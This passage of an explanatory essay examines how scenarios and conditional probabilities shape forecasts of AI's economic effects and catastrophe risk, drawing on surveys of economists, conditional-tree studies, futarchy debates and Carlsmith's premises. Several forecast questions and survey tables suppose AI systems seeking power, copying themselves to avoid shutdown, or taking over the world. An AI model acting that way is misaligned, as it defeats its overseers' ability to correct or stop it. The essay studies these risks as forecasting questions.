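Vividness and repetition can also affect people's estimates of risk. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 study in which Karyn Riddle varied how violent and vivid students' television programmes were, and how often the students watched them. Students who saw the most vivid violence, and saw it most often, gave higher estimates of real crime. Citrini's memo was vivid, and after a few days of headlines investors could hardly avoid it.

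Another result from the textbook chapter points the other way. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, because most people struggle to think of more than about eight. If the same applies to the future, an investor who had to work out alone how office layoffs could lead to mortgage defaults might find it difficult and conclude that such a chain of events was unlikely. A finished scenario spares the reader that effort. This is a guess, though, since Schwarz's experiment was about people's memories of themselves and not about the economy.

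### When experts consider many futures

If one story makes readers expect its ending, several stories with different endings might seem a good remedy. Business consultants sell a similar exercise, in which managers imagine a range of futures, partly to become less sure of the one they expect.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of political forecasting, had experts work through many detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*, a post on his blog Bet On It. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Each scenario had made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts hadn't lowered their probabilities for the other outcomes to compensate.

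Scaling the numbers back to 100% doesn't undo the damage. Here is an invented expert on Canada:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 78% | 49% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest holds | 15% | 45% | 28% |
| The whole country breaks up | 5% | 35% | 22% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | about 100% |

The total is now correct, but this expert considers a complete break-up more than four times as likely as before, despite learning nothing new about Canada.

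Tetlock's experts became less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for things that then didn't happen. Open-minded specialists in the country concerned were the worst affected, though one would expect them to benefit most. Experts committed to a single big theory mostly dismissed the stories, so their accuracy suffered less. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found a similar resistance in how experts think about the past. Those with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken a different course.

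This is a weak argument for dogmatism. Caplan notes that the open-minded experts were better forecasters in general. Canada also didn't break up, so anyone who dismissed that possibility was bound to look good. If Tetlock had run the exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988, the people who dismissed a break-up might have done worst. Considering more futures lowers a person's confidence in the one they started with, which is an improvement only if they were too confident. Two topics are too few to show how often that is the case.

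People can also learn to make fewer of these mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training course in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. The course took less than an hour and improved people's accuracy scores by 6 to 11% compared with those who hadn't taken it. It covered judgement in general, not just scenarios. But researchers in the same tournaments also taught some forecasters to imagine new futures, and in the same lesson warned them not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

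### Wording, format and number

A disclaimer like Citrini's makes clear that the authors aren't giving a probability. But readers still have to decide what to do with their money, so they will form some probability of their own, and Carroll's results with students suggest that imagining the scenario will raise it. None of these experiments compared the same scenario with and without a disclaimer, so Citrini's may have helped a good deal, and DoorDash's shares might have fallen further without it.

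The experiments also didn't test the features that make the memo read like a report: the past tense, the exact figures and the dated headlines. It's reasonable to suspect that all three contribute, because they make the crisis easier to picture. A more basic problem is that the past tense hides which figures are invented. Citrini writes that labour's share of American GDP declined from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and has dropped to 46% in the four years since AI took off. Citrini offers the first two figures as history and made up the third, but the paragraph presents all three as past events. A reader who checked the first two and found them accurate would have good reason to trust the third. Writers could fix this by marking where the data stop, whether or not the three features turn out to affect readers' judgement.

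The best evidence for a change of wording comes from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with students. When the students estimated the share of men over 55 before answering the combined question, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. When the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%. Rewording won't work everywhere. In a more famous problem, people judge from a character sketch whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The psychologists had little success in reducing errors on that problem, even with a logical argument or the offer of a bet.

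Citrini could still have asked readers to picture 100 versions of the next two years and count those in which AI replaces a large share of office workers. Readers would then count in how many of those unemployment passes 10%, and in how many of that smaller group the S&P 500 also loses 38%. A reader who answers 20, 5 and 3 can see that all three events together are less likely than the first event or the first two. If Citrini had wanted to add a cheerful scenario and a dull one, it could have asked readers to divide the same 100 futures among the three scenarios and a category for futures nobody has written down.

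## A survey of economists that separates conditions from probabilities

While investors argued about Citrini's memo, a team of economists and forecasters was finishing a survey in which they asked for the probability the memo had left out. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reported the answers in March in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his co-authors include Philip Tetlock, in whose earlier study experts on Canada gave inconsistent probabilities after imagining too many futures.

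The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The team used the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy research), 401 members of the public and 38 *superforecasters*, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Respondents took eight hours on average and had to write down the reasons for their answers. The economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

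### Three worlds for the end of 2030

The researchers described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, draft a novel that a mainstream publisher would accept, and drive a taxi anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and a robot can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

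A capability counted only if AI could do the task as reliably as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than the professional's pay. But the researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how much people used it, so regulation, social norms or slow integration might still keep a capable system out of most workplaces.

This wording keeps the consequence out of the condition. If the rapid scenario had said that AI replaces most office workers, a forecast of falling employment would have followed almost automatically. Instead, economists had to judge how far firms would adopt the technology, and they expected adoption to lag far behind it. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist thought generative AI would assist with only 24% of American working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

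The researchers asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world, and to estimate the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most frequent choice. Somebody could one day check the result, but this method makes each probability partly a forecast of how experts will vote. If AI could outdo every programmer but robots still could not do plumbing well, the panel could reasonably choose either of two scenarios.

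### What the economists answered

Each economist gave a probability for each scenario, a forecast of what would happen in it, and an *unconditional* forecast, which took everything into account. The table shows the average probabilities and the median forecasts. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in early 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
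|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation at the start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation at the start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that an extra percentage point of growth over 25 years would bring the American economy to $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the rapid path, compared with $43.7 trillion on the unconditional one. Still, growth of 3.5% is below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and no group's median came close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists mostly attributed this to the time it takes to put a technology to use. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity,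 and power stations and data centres take years to build.

The economists were also very uncertain about outcomes in the rapid scenario. The median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s, and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation in 2050. Participation of 45.5% would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

### Do the answers fit together?

The law of total probability also works for averages, so the economists' conditional forecasts should roughly add up to their unconditional one. For growth in the late 2040s, weighting each scenario's forecast by its probability gives:

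0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 0.77 + 1.33 + 0.49 = 2.59%

The economists' unconditional forecast was 2.5%. For 2025–2029, the same sum gives 2.47%, and the unconditional forecast was again 2.5%. The match is slightly worse for participation in 2050, where the weighted forecast is 57.6% and the economists gave 58.3% when asked directly.

The unconditional forecast stays close to past trends more because the economists expected AI to have a modest effect on growth than because they doubted AI would improve. They forecast growth of just 2.8% even in the moderate scenario, with its robot taxis and five-day software jobs. If we rule out the rapid scenario and give its 14% probability to the moderate one, the overall forecast falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

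However, the formula holds for averages, and these forecasts are medians. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expects growth of 20% if it happens. Otherwise, she expects growth between 1.5% and 2.5%, with every value in that range equally likely. Her average forecast is 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 20 ≈ 4.5%. Her median is just under 2.1%, because more than half of her probability is on the slower outcomes. The median would be the same if she expected growth of 200% in the rapid scenario instead of 20%.

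A group's median unconditional forecast can also differ from the weighted average of its median scenario forecasts, because the person with the median forecast for the slow scenario may not be the person with the median forecast for the rapid one. The AI experts' weighted forecasts for the late 2040s come to 3.7%, but their median unconditional forecast was 3.0%. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 3.1% to 10%. With answers this skewed, a gap of 0.7 points isn't evidence that anyone contradicted themselves.

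Checking each person's answers is a better test. Karger and colleagues looked for people whose scenario probabilities didn't sum to one, or whose conditional forecasts didn't fit their unconditional ones, and gave them a chance to revise. They dropped some of the forecasts that people left unrevised. The overall results changed little. Even so, the economists' published answers are consistent partly because of this checking, so their consistency doesn't show that economists naturally think this way.

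### How the researchers split the disagreement

Economists might give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it would do. Tom Cunningham reviewed such forecasts in 2025 and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger's team tested this by splitting up the *variance* of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

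The researchers first fitted a curve to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, both for the rapid scenario and for the unconditional forecast. They hadn't asked for low and high forecasts in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged those two into one and worked out what each person's other answers implied about it. This was impossible for some people, because their unconditional range was too narrow to contain their own rapid scenario. The researchers excluded those answers, which made up 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% of those for 2050.

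The total to explain is the variance of a growth rate drawn at random in three steps. The first step picks a scenario according to its average probability. The second picks a forecaster, favouring those who thought that scenario likely. The third picks a growth rate from that forecaster's curve.

The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% in it and 2% otherwise. B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% in it and 2.4% otherwise. The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%. A counts four times as much as B within it, so its average growth is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for the slower scenario and 3.58% overall. The variance that comes from which scenario happens is therefore:

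0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39

The total variance, including the spread of each forecaster's own curves, is 6.05, so the choice of scenario accounts for 89% of it and variation within a scenario for the other 11%. Each part can be divided further into the uncertainty that a single forecaster reports and the disagreement between forecasters. The table compares the invented pair with the real economists.

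| Source of the variance | Invented pair, growth | Economists, growth 2025–2029 | Economists, participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| One person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

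For the invented pair, disagreement about the pace of AI outweighs disagreement about its effects, as Cunningham would expect. For the real economists, disagreement about effects is larger, by a factor of about 50 for growth and 200 for participation. Both kinds of disagreement about growth are small compared with the uncertainty that individual economists reported.

The economists disagreed about the pace of AI, but this made little difference to their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For the rapid scenario, the lower quartile was about 7% and the upper quartile was 20%. They expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so that 13-point difference in probability changes an overall forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth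 forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios could have hidden some disagreement about pace, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress now appear to expect the same scenario. But it couldn't have hidden much. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate, the 0.6-point gap between those two growth forecasts would explain only about 4% of the total variance for 2025–2029, compared with 16.1% for disagreement within scenarios.

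A more serious problem is that the 16.1% can include disagreement that has nothing to do with AI. Karger's team attributes it to different beliefs about the economic effects of AI, but about two-thirds of it comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario. For participation in 2050, the share is four-fifths. An economist who worries about trade wars or an ageing population will forecast lower growth in every scenario, which adds to the disagreement even if their views about AI are typical. The result is therefore good evidence that disagreement about the pace of AI explains little of the spread in these forecasts, but weaker evidence that disagreement about AI's effects explains the rest. The gap between each economist's own rapid and slow forecasts would be a cleaner measure, since worries about trade or ageing would mostly cancel out.

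A second sample provides similar evidence. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists, used a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the 10% median in Karger's sample, but the median unconditional growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both. The samples contained different people, so other differences between them could also have affected the forecasts, but the result is what we'd expect if views about the pace of AI progress had little influence on growth forecasts.

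### Two economists who both expect 2.5%

If the survey had asked only for unconditional forecasts, it could not have shown whether economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would affect growth. Suppose Anna thinks rapid AI progress is 50% likely and expects growth of 3% with it and 2% without it. Ben thinks it is only 5% likely but expects growth of 12% with it and 2% without it. Anna's unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5%, and Ben's is also 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.5%.

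Anna and Ben appear to agree, but they would respond to news quite differently. If both came to believe, after a run of impressive new models, that rapid progress was 50% likely, Anna's forecast would stay the same and Ben's would jump to 7%. A finance minister who had consulted them before the news would not have known that one of the forecasts could change so easily. Ben's view, unlike Anna's, also gives the minister a reason to prepare for an unlikely boom.

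### The 10 million jobs

Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that about half of the fall in labour force participation in the rapid scenario, "equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs", would be due to AI. This forecast is conditional on the rapid scenario, so shortening it to "economists expect AI to destroy 10 million jobs" would misstate it.

The figure comes from subtracting one conditional forecast from another. Participation in 2050 is forecast to be 55.0% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. The researchers assume that AI displaces few workers in the slow scenario, so they attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. Applied to about 270 million people, that comes to 11 million, which they round down to 10 million because the method is rough. They also warn that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate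 AI's effect. In this report's terms, the rapid scenario is an observed condition rather than an imposed one. "Lost jobs" is also a loose description, since unemployed people who are still looking for work count as participants, and some of those who leave might be able to afford to retire.

A figure that accounted for the probability of each scenario would be much smaller than 10 million. The unconditional forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, which is 0.9 points below the slow scenario, or about 2.4 million people. Weighting the moderate and rapid scenarios by their probabilities gives a gap of 1.6 points, or 4.4 million people. The two estimates differ because the forecasts are medians.

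*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, where many of the authors work, handles the condition well. Its opening summary puts the 14% probability in the same sentence as the large effects on growth, inequality and participation, so anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the probability.

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, an article for investors, also presents the 10 million as conditional on the rapid scenario. But it misreports the probabilities, stating that "61% of economists expect moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030". The 61% was the average probability that economists gave to those two scenarios together. If every economist had said 61%, all of them would have thought such progress more likely than not. The published quartiles imply that between half and three-quarters held that view, so Morningstar's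 figure could be about right by coincidence.

The economists who gave the slow scenario 17% and 60% disagree about the technology trajectory, although the article also concludes from the variance results that experts "mostly agree" on it. They would be closer to agreeing that the trajectory has little effect on growth.

### What respondents had in mind

The rapid scenario covers research, programming, novels, management and robots together. AI that could do any desk job by 2030 but couldn't load a dishwasher would fit none of the three descriptions well. Two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may therefore picture different worlds, and this may explain some of their apparent disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small. In the written answers, respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress at desk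 work and slower progress in robotics. Their assumptions were therefore reassuringly consistent, but many respondents were forecasting for a world somewhat different from the one described.

The scenarios and the forecasts also cover different periods. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the "2030" growth forecasts cover the five years up to the beginning of 2030, so the 3.3% is growth in the years leading up to the rapid scenario. The 2050 forecasts extend 20 years past the scenarios, which don't specify how AI develops in that time. An economist could expect slow progress until 2030 and superhuman AI by 2035. Her 2050 forecast for the slow scenario would then include most of the effects that it must leave out for the 10 million figure to be right.

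Nobody has a track record at this sort of forecast. The superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, and economists have never had to forecast growth in a world where machines do most tasks better than people. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and the researchers suspect that respondents may have stayed too close to them. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 finished. Only two of the final 69 economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. Adjusting the results for experience and continent made little difference, but it can't correct them if economists with strong views about AI were more or less willing than others to spend eight hours on the subject.

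The survey also gives almost no information about the risk of catastrophe, because the lowest figure respondents had to give was a 10th percentile. An economist who thought that rapid progress carried a 9% chance of human extinction could have entered an ordinary recession as the 10th percentile, and the 9% would appear nowhere in the results. The researchers did tell respondents to enter growth of −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease, and one economist wrote that humanity might lose control of AI in the rapid scenario, "potentially destroying most of human civilization".

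## Conditional questions about AI catastrophe

Karger's survey gave economists almost no way to record a risk of human extinction. He and several of his co-authors had already studied that risk directly in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for events that might happen within a few decades and would help forecasters judge whether AI will wipe out humanity. The final question was whether the human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

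### From interviews to questions

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, 13 of whom put the chance of extinction above 10%, and three superforecasters, who put it lower. Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then named an event, often one that could happen by 2030, that they thought was at least 10% likely and would change their probability substantially. Supposing that this event had happened, they named a further one for around 2050, and then another for around 2070, giving a new probability of extinction at each step.

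The result is a *conditional tree*. It looks like reactor engineers' event trees, but its links don't have to be causal. The team accepted any event that would change a forecast, whether or not it would itself make extinction more likely.

McCaslin's team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team kept mainly the questions that scored well, plus two picked at random from the lower half. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts also took part in this round, but each answered only three or six questions.

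### How the team measured informativeness

A useful question has to be able to change a forecast, and the change has to have a reasonable chance of happening. The team combined the two in a measure called the *value of information* (VOI). If A is the earlier event and C is extinction:

VOI = P(A) × D(P(C|A), P(C)) + P(not A) × D(P(C|not A), P(C))

D measures how far a new probability, q, is from the old one, p. The team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). To make the scores easier to read, the team divided each by the highest possible score, which a forecaster would get from learning the answer to the final question. A score of 5% therefore means the earlier event is expected to remove 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

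For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling, using their money or the internet, or getting certain homes and jobs. This person thought the event would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which implies that the chance of extinction is about 0.05% if the event doesn't happen. The VOI is then 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020 and the maximum is 0.0079, so the score is 25%. The score is so high because half of this person's total risk of extinction came from an event with a one-in-200 chance.

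The table gives the average scores for some of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6% | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, money or other basics | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
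| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned with its designers' intentions | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2030, an AI passes a Turing test that two technologists have bet on | 43% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Turing test question was a popular one on Metaculus, a forecasting website. McCaslin and colleagues compared ten such questions with 13 of their own, and nine of theirs were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that settle by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the Metaculus questions.

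That figure is less reliable than it sounds. The second row's 3.6% depends on the one person who scored 25%. Without them, the average would be about 0.5% and the nine would drop to about six. The comparison also favours the team's questions, because most of them had already scored well with the same eight people or with colleagues standing in for the experts, while the team chose the other questions for their popularity. The two questions picked at random from the lower half give mixed evidence. One scored 0.26%, higher than eight of the ten popular questions, but the other scored 0.02%, lower than seven of them. The team stresses that the sample is tiny, and the differences between its individual questions weren't statistically significant for either group.

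### What the estimates were, and when

In the main survey, conducted in July 2023, the superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25% and the experts gave it 16.8%. The team had selected worried experts and sceptical superforecasters, so neither group is representative of its profession.

Seven of the superforecasters returned in early 2024 to judge all 16 combinations of four events happening or not. By then their average estimate of the risk had risen to 0.94%, largely because one had moved from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. It isn't clear whether the news or the exercise had changed their minds. The group's estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

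The four events would still leave most of the disagreement unresolved. In a separate project in spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts argue for eight weeks. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the other group's was 20%. One of the best questions they found for 2030 was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer to such a question could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

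Axios reported in September 2026 that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put p(doom) at 10–20% and Elon Musk put it at around 20%. These more recent numbers don't update the earlier ones, because neither man was answering the question about 5,000 survivors. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### How a conditional pair works

In August 2024, the institute put the study's final question and four of the earlier events on Metaculus, where anyone can now forecast on them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also lists four *conditional pairs*, each linking one of these events to extinction.

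A conditional pair consists of two questions about the same outcome, one assuming that a condition is met and the other assuming that it isn't. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Google's owner would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Bing's share is the "parent" question and the company's value is the "child". When the parent question is settled, Metaculus scores only the forecasts for the branch that happened and annuls the other branch, so nobody gains or loses points on it.

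A pair of conditional questions gives both P(C|A) and P(C|not A), and scenario writers tend to forget the second. A reader who also has a forecast for the parent question, P(A), can calculate P(C) and compare it with the forecast for the child question.

If the condition is rare, however, Metaculus will almost always annul the more interesting branch. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI kills a million people without an adequate response. At that probability, a forecast of what would follow has a 94% chance of never being scored, so a careless answer hurts its author's score very little on average. Even 100 separate pairs, each with a 1% condition, would have a 37% chance of yielding no scored "yes" branch.

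A larger batch of questions doesn't help much either. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 conditional questions whose conditions each have a 2% chance, and always gives the outcome a 10% chance if the condition is met. About 20 conditions will come true, so if the forecaster is right, we'd expect about two of the outcomes to follow. If the true figure were 5%, there would still be a 26% chance of two or more. So even after 1,000 questions, we couldn't say with much confidence whether the forecaster was wrong by a factor of two.

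Forecasts of extinction are also hard to reward. The pairs settle in 2100, and if the answer is yes, the human population will have fallen below 5,000 at some point and Metaculus probably won't be awarding points. A forecaster who cared only about the score should therefore say 0%, so the forecasts are useful only if people answer honestly for other reasons.

McCaslin and colleagues addressed this by looking for earlier events that were at least 10% likely, so that some of them would happen. But they admit that nobody knows whether people are good at conditional forecasts. Many of their superforecasters first gave answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if it happens, can't consistently put the overall risk of extinction below 0.5%.

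### Evidence of danger, or a cause of it?

The experts would consider extinction about 1.9 times as likely as before if AI systems kept many people from voting or accessing their money by 2030. Will Aldred, who read the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising. He accepted that such an event would be evidence of a more dangerous world, but thought it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk.

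The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of event might provoke little response. It added that in the 2023 argument between sceptics and worried experts, the worried group had considered incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Those incidents would have made the group less worried, mostly for Aldred's reason.

Both answers are conditional probabilities, and each mixes the evidence an event would provide with the effects it would have. In another example, the superforecasters became slightly less worried when they assumed that nobody would have built a capable, aligned AI by 2070, even though such a future sounds alarming. McCaslin's team suspects that they took it as a sign that nobody had built any highly capable AI at all.

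The mixture matters most when the condition is a policy, for the same reason that a failed brake differed from a removed one. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI is dangerous, and that it causes a catastrophe 20% of the time if it is and 1% of the time if it isn't. A pause in development would halve the risk in either case. Governments pause in half of the dangerous cases, because they see alarming incidents, but in only 5% of the others.

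| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that accurate forecasters would give in a conditional pair | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Risk if someone imposed the choice regardless of the danger | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Even though the forecasters made no mistake, a minister who read their two conditional forecasts as advice would conclude that a pause more than doubles the risk, when it actually halves it.

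### Can a market choose the policy?

Economists and bloggers have argued about this problem for years because of *futarchy*, Robin Hanson's proposal that governments base decisions on conditional betting markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, made the general objection that the probabilities these markets estimate aren't causal. In 2022, Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* compared the markets with observational studies in medicine, which have the same weakness.

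If the government promised to do whatever the market recommends, its private fears couldn't influence the choice. But Dynomight's later essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that the problem would remain, because the market's own information would influence the choice instead.

In the essay's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everybody who bet on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B, because they will get a refund if other people discover that it always lands tails and its price collapses, and will win if people discover that it always lands heads.

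Somebody has since tried this with real traders, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reports that the traders did bid B's price well above A's, though Dynomight concedes that the prices were right by the close. Hanson thinks the bias arises only if traders set prices, new information then arrives, and the decision comes last. The organiser can avoid it by announcing the decision shortly before making it and by letting people with inside information trade.

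Dynomight also describes a market in which the bias would last until the close, because nobody knows the closing date. Each day the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing, and there is an equal chance that the organiser reveals coin B's type. In 200 such markets, about 100 close before the organiser reveals anything. If B has the higher price, the organiser flips it in all of these and gets 59 heads. In the other 100, the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips B only in the 59 cases where it always lands heads. That makes 118 heads from 159 flips, so a contract on B is worth 74 cents, even though B has only a 59% chance of heads. The organiser therefore picks B, the worse coin, if the market closes without a reveal.

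Hanson agrees that this price would be misleading, and suggests a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. That is a good solution for a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive, but it helps less with AI catastrophes, because many of the conditions forecasters care about, such as a safeguard failing, aren't decisions and nobody can schedule them.

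A reader of Dynomight's essay offers another partial defence. The distortion is worst for options that traders expect to lose, since they can buy those cheaply and will probably get their money back. Once an option looks likely to win, traders have to consider what it would do. So the best option might still win even if the prices of the others are wrong. But this defence doesn't help when the condition is rare, because it accepts that the prices of unlikely options may be wrong.

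### Deciding partly by lottery

Both sides accept that random decisions solve the problem. If people decide by lottery whether to pause AI development, a pause gives no evidence about how dangerous AI is, and the two rows of the table above become the same.

The decision doesn't have to be entirely random. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a 2014 result from Chen and colleagues that forecasters have an incentive to be honest if every option has some chance of selection and the organiser scales their scores in inverse proportion to that chance. If an option has a 1% chance, the organiser multiplies any payment for it by 100. A forecaster then expects to earn as much from a good forecast about an unlikely option as about a likely one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that the random selection can heavily favour the options forecast to turn out best, so most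 decisions would still follow the market.

*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a real market whose organisers asked traders which scientific findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. The organisers could afford to repeat only some of the studies. They chose these partly at random and scaled the payments in this way so that traders wouldn't neglect studies they thought unlikely to be repeated.

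A wasted replication uses up some money and a few months, but under such a lottery a government would occasionally have to release an AI system that forecasters considered dangerous. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the general problem that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast. It proposes paying forecasters according to an observable stand-in for each option's consequences, which leaves the decision-maker free to pick the best option. For AI, the stand-in might be how a safeguard performs in a simulated attack, though the forecasts would then be only as good as the simulation.

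### The share of catastrophes that a scenario explains

People can also get a conditional probability backwards. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey, published in 2021, about which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely. They had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among possible explanations:

| Explanation | Average share |
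|---|---|
| One hostile system rapidly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail disastrously | 16% |
| Systems pursue easily measured goals, and people gradually lose influence | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The 16% in the first row is P(scenario|catastrophe), the chance that a hostile AI takes over the world given that a catastrophe happens. To get the probability of the scenario itself, a reader must multiply the 16% by the chance of a catastrophe. Two people could give identical answers in the survey and still disagree about that probability, since someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% gets 0.16%, and someone who puts it at 20% gets 3.2%.

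The share also differs from the chance that a dangerous situation ends in catastrophe. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI helps to start a major war, and that 4% of such wars lead to an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe by this route is then 0.2%. If the total risk from AI is 1.6%, war accounts for 12.5% of it, or one in eight AI catastrophes, even though 96% of such wars end without one. Neither the 12.5% nor the 96% is the chance of such a war, which is 5%.

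Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Every explanation received a share of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave at least one explanation 10% or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that AI could cause a disaster by 2070 into six premises and judged how likely each was, assuming the earlier ones were true.

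| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands strategy | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
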